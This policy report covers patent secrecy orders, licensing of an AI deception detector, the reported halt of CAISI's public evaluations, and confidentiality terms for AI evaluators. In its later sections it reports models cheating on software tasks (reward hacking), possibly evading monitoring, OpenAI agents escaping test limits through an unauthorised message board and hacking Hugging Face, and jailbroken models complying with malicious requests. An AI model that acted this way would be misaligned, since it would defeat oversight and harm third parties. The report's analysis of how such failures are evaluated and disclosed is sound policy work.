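| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024. The NSA requested two, its first in at least five years. Most orders still concern government inventors or contractors. The statistics list agencies and types of order but not technologies, so outsiders cannot use them to tell whether any of the 6,543 orders covers an AI method.

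### What an inventor can recover

The owner can claim compensation once the application would otherwise be ready for approval. The agency may settle the claim in full. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. A House committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real".

In July 2007, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanović applied for a patent on a system that sprays fluid from an aircraft's tail to blind heat-seeking missiles. A secrecy order followed in January 2009. Examiners found the invention patentable in 2011, the Air Force rejected a claim for compensation, and the couple sued in 2014. The order was lifted during the case, and the patent issued in January 2015. The case ended that December with a payment of $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

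An inventor normally proves a loss by pointing to interested customers or investors, but a secrecy order forbids the conversations that would produce this evidence. In *Constant v. United States*, the court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and licensing could count as damage. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* reports that the inventor still recovered nothing after trial because the evidence was too speculative. A university could at least show what it had earned from similar patents, but its researchers' lost publications would be harder to value in money.

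### Why a preprint defeats most orders

A secrecy order can be imposed only on an invention in a patent application. If the team posts its paper and never files, the Act does not apply. The NSA's director conceded this in 1979, saying that if an inventor had published in academic journals instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

The team can also publish first and patent later. American law lets inventors file up to a year after they first disclose an invention, and since 2013 this grace period has covered public use and sales abroad as well as at home. Nestor argues that the change weakened the Secrecy Act, which relies on inventors filing before they disclose. By the time an examiner reads the application for the detector, every large AI company and any interested foreign laboratory could have had the preprint for months. An order could still cover details that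 the paper left out, such as the exact training settings or unreleased code.

A university that publishes before filing would probably lose its patent rights in China and many European countries, which have much narrower grace periods than the United States. If it wants those rights, it will file first, but its researchers can post their preprint the same afternoon. Any secrecy order may come much later; the Damnjanovićs' took almost 18 months to arrive.

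Nestor suggests removing the grace period for inventions that could fall under an order, provided the government publishes enough of its list to warn inventors. This would deter few AI researchers from publishing, because most publish to build a career and would not hold back a paper to save a patent. Nestor also thinks secrecy orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional prior restraints. Courts seldom rule on this, partly because the government can lift an order once someone sues and then argue that the case is moot.

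Even if a secrecy order arrived in time, only some of the reasons for secrecy would justify it. A defence agency could plausibly say that cheaper training helps a hostile state, or that better agents help its hackers. Faster progress by everyone is not obviously a matter of national security, and commercial rivalry does not count as one. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on withholding patents whose publication would harm the country's economic security, but the statute still refers only to national security.

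### Open, exclusive and conditional licences

If the university receives no secrecy order, it has to choose a licence. It could let everyone use the detector free of charge, as Volvo did with its patented three-point seat belt in 1959. The team would hardly need a patent for this, since a published paper already prevents others from patenting the same method. But with a patent, the university could withdraw the free licence from a company that sues other users. The Apache 2.0 software licence contains such a clause, and OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively.

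An exclusive licence would bring in more money, but it would leave every other company's models without the detector. The usual argument for exclusivity is that a company will not spend years turning an invention into a product if competitors can copy it. That makes sense for a drug that needs clinical trials, but a developer could probably start using the detector within weeks, so exclusivity would encourage little extra investment.

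The third choice is a licence with conditions on safe use. In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its gene-editing patents to Monsanto on condition that the company did not use them to make sterile seeds or gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. BLOOM, a language model trained on a French public supercomputer, was released in 2022 under a licence that forbids a list of harmful uses. The university could license its probe for monitoring models but not for training them, or let only companies that submit to outside tests use it for training.

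| Licence | Effect on safety | Effect on capabilities | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Any developer can use the detector | Any developer can train more cheaply | None |
| Exclusive | One company's models benefit | One company gains a lead | Highest |
| Monitoring only | Any developer can use the detector | Limited if the university can enforce it | Low |

The monitoring-only licence seems to suit a public alignment programme because it permits monitoring while prohibiting other uses, which a published paper cannot do, but its effectiveness depends entirely on enforcement.

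### Enforcing a condition on AI training

The patent might not survive a challenge. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. An appeals court held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) that applying standard machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough either. Later that year, the Patent Office's leadership revived a DeepMind application for a method of training a model on new tasks without losing its old skills, reasoning that the method improved the model itself. By that reasoning, the university could find the faster training easier to patent than the lie detector, which a court might see as a standard classifier applied to activations.

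Breaches would also be hard to detect. A gene drive leaves traces in living organisms, but a chatbot's users cannot see how the developer trained it. Suppose a licence to use a training method would cost $10 million, and a company uses the method secretly instead of paying. An American court would normally award at least a reasonable royalty, here the unpaid fee, and could triple it for deliberate infringement. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected penalty is at most $3 million, so the company can expect to save at least $7 million by cheating. Ignoring legal costs and the risk of an injunction, damages deter the company only if the chance of getting caught is above one in three. A whistleblower might raise it that far, but a university cannot count on one.

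An American patent has little force abroad. A laboratory in Hangzhou could train a model with the patented method and offer it to American customers over the internet. US law restricts imports of goods made by a patented process, but an appeals court decided in 2003, in a case about drug research, that this covers manufactured articles and not information. A trained model would probably count as information. The university that holds the patent could also file in China, at some expense, but to enforce the patent there it would have to prove that a Chinese company had used the method inside its own data centre.

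Patents are also slow. An American patent takes more than two years on average to be granted, and the university normally cannot sue anyone until then. At the pace given in the RAND study of algorithmic secrets, the computing needed for a given result falls eightfold in two years. The Patent Office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, with enough detail for a skilled engineer to repeat the method. Criminals and foreign laboratories, who are the least likely to ask for a licence, can then read it for free.

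A patent can hinder safety research. American courts recognise almost no exemption for academic experiments, and Duke University lost that defence in 2002 in a suit brought by one of its former professors. An outside group might need the patent owner's permission to test the detector, so any sensible licence would expressly allow such tests.

All of this assumes a person invented the method. Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that an AI system cannot be named as an inventor. If the team's AI agents conceived the method with no real human contribution, nobody could patent it, and the university would have no patent rights to license.

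Conditions in patent licences have some value against large American and European companies, which have lawyers, auditors and reputations to protect. They do nothing to stop misuse by criminals. They are also less effective at slowing everyone down than they look, because engineers who have read the patent can try to design a slightly different method that it does not cover.

### British law and the UK AISI tools

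Britain has no equivalent of Bayh-Dole. Under the Patents Act 1977 an employer owns what its staff invent in the course of their normal duties, and other ownership questions depend on the terms of the grant. Until 1985 a state body had first refusal on publicly funded inventions, but universities now generally keep them.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns a university's funded invention | The university, if it claims title in time | Usually the university, as employer |
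| What the government may do with the patent | Use it free of charge | Use it for public services, usually for payment |
| Reason for secrecy | National security | National security or the safety of the public |
| Review of secrecy | Renewal every year | Within nine months of filing, then every year |
| Compensation for secrecy | A legal right, but hard to prove | At the minister's discretion, in cases of hardship |
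| Filing abroad | Six months' wait, or a licence | Six weeks' wait or permission, for sensitive inventions only |
| Maximum prison term for disclosure | Two years | Two years |

The British ground of public safety fits AI misuse better than the American test does, because an official worried about attacks on hospitals would not have to argue that a criminal gang threatens national security. But British secrecy directions also depend on a patent application, so the same objection applies to them. The British government is more open about what it looks for. Nestor compares the blacked-out American list of 2009 with an almost complete British one from 2008, and doubts that the Americans needed to hide so much.

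Secrecy works best when the inventor wants it. Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, five years before he asked other physicists to stop publishing. He assigned the patent to the Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret, and the Patent Office did not publish it until 1949. Szilard had also kept the details out of journals, which few AI researchers would do for a patent.

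By contrast, the British government has made its own AI testing software open source. UK AISI's releases include the testing framework Inspect (2024), ControlArena (2025) for experiments on controlling AI agents, and Transect (2026) for following an agent's work. Inspect carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. The licence does not require that the code be used safely. A company can run Inspect to look for dangerous behaviour, or to check whether a model in training is getting better at programming.

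Inspect's open licence is easy to defend because the software measures models and contains no instructions for training them. The licence also lets laboratories and governments run the same tests and compare results. If a British team built the deception detector, UK AISI could release the monitoring code on the same terms and withhold the training code. Withholding it would delay others by a few months at best, because anyone who had the probe could still try using it as a reward in training.

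### Ownership under the Genesis Mission

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created the largest American programme of public AI research, instructs the Energy Secretary to establish "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization". These policies must cover inventions that come out of AI-directed experiments. The order does not specify who should own the results, and it sets no deadline for the policies, although it gives the secretary between 60 and 270 days for several other tasks.

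An executive order cannot override an Act of Congress, and this one requires officials to carry it out consistently with the law. A university with a Genesis grant therefore keeps its Bayh-Dole rights unless the Department of Energy declares exceptional circumstances. This affects many universities. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards worth $159 million in October 2026, and MIT, Harvard and several University of California campuses are among the leaders.

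The order creates no new classification powers. It requires the programme's shared computing platform to meet existing classification and security standards, and outside partners to comply with classification and export-control rules. The secretary must also set up strict vetting for everyone who uses the platform. The order mentions publication only as one of the achievements to be counted in an annual report to the president.

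Access could matter more than ownership here. If the team had built its detector on the Genesis platform, the university could own the patent while the model, data and training records stayed on government computers. The researchers could describe the method in a paper, but other scientists would need the Energy Department's approval to repeat the original experiment.

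## The US order to stop publishing AI evaluations

In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Those reports measured what models could do and how well their safeguards worked, and did not present new alignment methods. But a public alignment programme with its own staff could receive the same instruction, because scientists at a government laboratory need their superiors' approval to publish. A university that owns its results can usually publish them without asking the government.

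### What CAISI published before June 2026

CAISI's September 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much a public evaluation could reveal. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with four named American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. The report also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

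In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable from China at the time, but less capable than the leading American models. CAISI published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of government actions, reports that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations. That is more likely the number it had completed, because its known public reports are far fewer and it also tested American models privately before their release.

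CAISI's private testing was growing. In early May, it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed the web page section on the three new agreements without explanation.

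### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) links this turn towards caution partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding flaws in existing software.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reprints the order with comments by CNAS experts. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models. These agencies set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers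 "as appropriate".

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms apply to this access. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

The order does not mention CAISI or its reports. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in the new process, through NIST, CAISI's parent body. The classified benchmarks cover hacking, but not biological weapons, honesty or any other part of alignment. The text would not stop CAISI from publishing a report on how often a model lies.

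### The reported instruction

Everything known about the instruction to CAISI comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported it on 9 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

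The White House neither confirmed nor denied the story. Its spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The administration has not published the instruction, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cairncross put it in writing or exactly which reports it covered. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the instruction as applying to reports on the capabilities of leading models.

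There is no public evidence that anyone formally classified CAISI's existing reports, and NIST's website still carries several of them. The order classifies the new cyber benchmarking process, but a pause on publication is a different kind of restriction, in which superiors tell staff not to release evaluations even if they are unclassified.

### A partial return to publication

CAISI continued to publish some research after the *Journal*'s story, so an Associated Press story on ABC News of 8 November was too sweeping when it said that CAISI had stopped publishing. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s story. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report on Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.

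CAISI still publishes guidance on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model's help, for example in planning a cyberattack.

Publication has therefore resumed for Chinese models and general methods, but as of early December 2026, CAISI does not appear to have resumed reports on named American models. The joint report on Kimi K3 compares it with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, although the 2025 DeepSeek report named its American comparison models.

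### Questions from Congress

The first formal objection came from Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supports a strong role for the NSA and accepts that some information needs protection, but he argues that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

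On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary to provide "specific justifications" for blocking the reports by 1 September. He mainly complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to research these subjects and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

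Haste may explain part of this gap. The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber capabilities, and CAISI had just lost its director. Khanna asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all.

### The freedom-of-information suit

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and then sued.

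The White House science office released 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. He learned little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office refused in a letter to Protect Democracy that had become public by early November.

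The suit is about the rules for testing, not the results. Someone could make a similar request for CAISI's unpublished evaluations, but the law exempts classified information, internal deliberations and companies' confidential business information. An evaluation of an unreleased American model could fall under all three exemptions. A judge can order CAISI to release existing records that no exemption covers, but cannot order it to write a report for the public.

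### What an evaluation gives away

The administration has not publicly explained the halt. According to the *Journal*'s sources, it came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The stated purpose of the pause was to wait until the new order was in operation, which would also make sense if officials wanted to prevent CAISI and the NSA from issuing conflicting assessments.

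The report on Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is a good test of the security argument because it covers hacking and appeared after the halt. One of its two tests is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the unnamed American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, which the strongest models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

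The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed all the steps in one of ten attempts.

A criminal could learn from the report that Kimi K3 will attempt an attack and sometimes succeeds against a weakly defended network. That might help the criminal choose a model, but anyone who tried Kimi K3 would soon discover the same thing. The report contains no working attack, no list of the 32 steps and no prompts. It also gave network defenders a warning a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

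The report also lets readers judge how reliable its results are. UK AISI and CAISI give the number of attempts, so readers can work out that one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. They also disclose that they tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so those scores do not measure what an ordinary customer could do.

The table gives rough judgements of how useful each part of an evaluation would be to different readers.

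| Part of an evaluation | Use to an attacker | Use to a rival developer | Use to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of named models | Some help in choosing a model | Shows the size of the gap | Lets customers and legislators compare models |
| Whether the safeguards held | Shows which model to try first | Little | Warns users and puts pressure on the developer |
| Prompts that defeated the safeguards | High until the developer responds | Some | Little |
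| Working attacks on real software | High until someone repairs the software | Little | Little |
| Test questions | Some, if they describe dangerous tasks | Lets it train a model for the test | Lets outsiders check the test |
| Methods, number of attempts and error margins | Hardly any | Some help with its own testing | Shows how far to trust the result |

CAISI could withhold the prompts, the attacks and some of the questions, and publish the rest. James Sanders, an expert at CNAS, calls the classified process unusual because evaluators often keep test questions secret but routinely publish their results and methods, even for cyber risks.

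Concern about rivals does not explain the halt well either. A foreign laboratory can learn from a score how far behind it is, but not how to catch up. If knowing the size of the gap were dangerous, the government would have had reason to withhold the Kimi K3 report too, since Moonshot could learn from it how its model compared with the best American ones. UK AISI also still reports on named American models, so the halt keeps less information from an attacker than it seems to.

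Secrecy is easier to defend for the threshold that determines which models the NSA reviews, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that secrecy would also let officials widen or narrow the review without telling anyone. Sanders adds that a fixed threshold would cover a growing share of models as the technology spreads, while a rising one would cover only the most advanced. If the threshold is secret, the public cannot tell which the government has chosen.

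### Lost evidence and political control

Much of the criticism concerns the loss of evidence from a tester that does not sell the models. Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that powerful systems need regular checks against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. He contrasts AI-written mathematical proofs, which anyone can check, with incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Companies disclosed some of these incidents, but outsiders cannot independently find out how often such incidents happen.

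Secret results also make it harder to hold the government to account. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Fable, offline for more than two weeks. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but that its findings apparently had little influence. Because CAISI did not publish its findings, nobody outside the government can judge whether they supported the ban.

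Other critics worry that political control could lead officials to alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices, ABC News reported. Some people see an advantage in this arrangement, because a centre closer to the president might gain influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force.

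Nobody has reported an altered finding, but CAISI is in a weak position to resist pressure to alter one. The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has run the centre since then.

The choice of reports also looks political, whatever the motive. CAISI has published results that show Chinese models behind American ones, but the US government publishes no results on the faults of named American models. Confidentiality would explain only part of this. CAISI tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers, who may insist on secrecy before release, while anyone can test a Chinese model that is free to download. But that would not explain why CAISI omits the names of American models that are already on sale.

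The new cyber process has a related weakness. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes.

### A restriction without rules

The instruction to CAISI has fewer safeguards than the formal methods of secrecy. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, for example, forbids officials to classify something merely to prevent embarrassment. It also requires them to set a date or event for releasing anything they classify.

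| Restriction | Published criteria | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification under the 2009 order | Identifiable damage to national security | Usually 10 years, and up to 25 | To the agency, then to a panel of several agencies |
| Patent secrecy order | Harm to national security, as defined by statute | One year, renewable | To the Secretary of Commerce |
| Instruction to CAISI | None | None | None |

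The *Journal*'s sources said the pause would last while the government carried out the June order. The White House finished the testing framework in August, but in November the Associated Press still described the pause as in force. Because no instruction has been published, nobody can show that the government has broken the pause's terms.

CAISI's staff also have little legal protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A court would probably see the CAISI halt as the government's decision about its own publications, even if it might have struck down an order against a private author like Howard Morland. NSDD-189, the presidential directive on fundamental research, might cover some of NIST's work, but it gives scientists no right to sue.

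Suppose the team with the honesty method worked at CAISI instead of a university. A White House official worried about AI agents that hack into hospitals could ask the centre's acting director to hold the paper until the government had a policy on such agents. The official would not need to show that the method was dangerous, set a date for a decision or tell the public that the paper existed. The researchers could resign, but they would have to leave the model and data behind.

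A university with a federal grant could refuse such a request and publish, though informal pressure might still work, as it did with Xerox in 1989. Where a public alignment programme does its research therefore affects how easily a government can stop publication, even if the programme has a written policy of openness.

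## Confidential information from AI companies

A university has less freedom to publish if its work depends on information that an AI company supplied in confidence. Public safety bodies often need such information, including unreleased models, training details and incident reports. Companies that share it voluntarily can set conditions that restrict publication as tightly as a government order would.

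### Why safety bodies ask and companies hesitate

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but by then the developer has finished training it and customers depend on it. Evaluators also learn more if they can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and test a version without safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to both for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated so often on software tasks that its score depended on how the cheating was counted. The model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and on tasks that take more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

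Some questions can't be answered without access to the company. METR warned that a later model might appear to misbehave less only because it had learned to evade monitoring, and that testing a finished model from outside the company can't rule this out.

Incident reports cover failures that no test was designed to find. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs its science committee, asked the minister for AI what reporting rules applied. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have heard of the incident.

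Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Companies also worry about leaks, since every outsider who holds a secret is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from any leak, METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal code name and shows its output only to the researchers evaluating it.

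Companies also have a less respectable reason to keep results confidential, since a bad result can drive away customers. Outsiders can't tell whether a company removed a passage to avoid embarrassment or to protect a training method.

### UK AISI's reports

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described a body that would test models but not regulate them. Leading companies had promised access, and the institute would share its results "as appropriate". According to the paper, competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies can tell one another, and the institute could serve as a trusted intermediary. In February 2024 the institute said it would publish selected results and leave out proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

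The UK AI Safety Institute published its first test results in May 2024, covering five models labelled Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. The models were already in public use, so withholding their names protected the companies' reputations more than their secrets. It also meant that customers could not tell which models had done worst on the other tests, and no developer faced public pressure to improve. Anonymity may still have been worthwhile, because the institute was six months old and depended on the companies' goodwill.

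UK AISI at first kept the models it tested anonymous, but later began naming them. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as the first models to defeat its hardest simulated company network. Both succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute also disclosed that it had tested them with safeguards off and no active defenders, and that a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

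That report is much more useful to readers than the one from 2024. But openness was easy in this case, because the result supported the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had already given both models. It would be harder if a report found a danger that the developer denied.

It is unclear from the institute's public documents what would happen then. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but these cover cooperation in general terms and are not legally binding. The detailed testing agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company may read a report in advance, remove passages or delay it. Companies also publish some of the institute's findings themselves. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it included outside testers' results in its own reports on new models "where possible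 and relevant", which lets OpenAI choose which results to include.

A company that dislikes the terms can decline to take part. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute (presumably UK AISI). The refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government could review the most advanced models.

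### American confidentiality law

Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. For 45 years, courts usually asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for figures on food-stamp spending at individual shops. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The court did not decide whether the promise is always necessary.

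An AI company can easily meet this standard for its training data or an incident report. It has to show that it keeps the material private, and a confidentiality agreement provides the agency's promise to do the same. Since 2016 an agency has also had to foresee some harm from disclosure before withholding a record, but judges disagree about how much this adds to Exemption 4.

Exemption 4 permits officials to keep information secret, while the Trade Secrets Act forbids them to reveal it without legal authority. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. A company that learns of a planned release can sue the agency to prevent it.

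Neither law clearly covers a score that government scientists calculated themselves, unless it reveals something the company told them. Cooperative research and development agreements, which are standard contracts between federal laboratories and companies, can fill this gap. CAISI's parent body, NIST, used them for its AI safety consortium. Confidential information that the company brings stays protected with no fixed end date. The agency can also withhold results produced under the agreement for up to five years, if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. Five years is very long in this field, since the computing needed for a given result falls about 180-fold in that time at the pace given in the RAND study of algorithmic secrets.

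### British, European and Californian rules

Anyone can send UK AISI a freedom-of-information request. Officials can use the British exemption for commercial interests only if disclosure would be likely to harm those interests, and they must still release the information if the public interest favours it. A separate exemption protects information that someone else supplied in confidence. It has no public-interest test of its own, but it applies only if the supplier could sue for breach of confidence over the disclosure, and the courts recognise a public-interest defence to such claims.

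The national security exemption also requires officials to weigh the public interest. They do not have to do so for information that came from, or relates to, bodies such as GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. If UK AISI works on a hacking test with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, officials could therefore withhold much of the file whatever the company wants.

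Unlike Britain, the European Union can demand documents and access to general-purpose models, and enforce those demands with fines. Article 78 of its AI Act limits authorities to requesting data they strictly need to assess a risk. They must protect trade secrets and source code, keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it. But the article expressly leaves them free to exchange information with one another and issue warnings about dangers.

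California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that aggregates the incidents without identifying any company.

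The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Many failures that would interest alignment researchers therefore never reach the state. The same law lets companies remove sensitive passages from the safety frameworks they publish. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years.

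### The terms that evaluators obtained in 2026

Evaluators outside government have no legal powers, so their contracts show how much openness a company will accept when it could refuse. METR worked under three sets of terms in 2026 and agreed to a fourth. It began with a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which produced the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| Arrangement | What the evaluator saw | The company's power over publication |
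|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | The companies' most capable internal models, and private information on how they used and monitored AI | No right to approve the report, but each company could redact private information or withdraw without METR saying so |
| OpenAI and METR, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report |
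| Anthropic and METR, October | Access similar to an employee's, for six METR staff | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), November | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The June terms were the most restrictive. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, although METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that reviewers would look only for confidential material. METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review, but it told readers not to treat the exercise as robust oversight.

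The autumn agreements removed the need for approval. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could still require redaction of certain sensitive findings. On paper, OpenAI has more control because it can also ask for a delay. An assessor can presumably refuse, but may not want to if it hopes to be invited back.

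A broad enough right to redact can have much the same effect as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than "narrow" suggests. The assessment began in August, two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, which may explain the difference. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers.

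This argument for the redactions appeals to capabilities spillover, and it could well be sincere. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, so its best evidence probably described what worked. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell which consideration mattered more.

METR could publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The work took over eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews with staff, and outsiders cannot repeat it from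 the published report.

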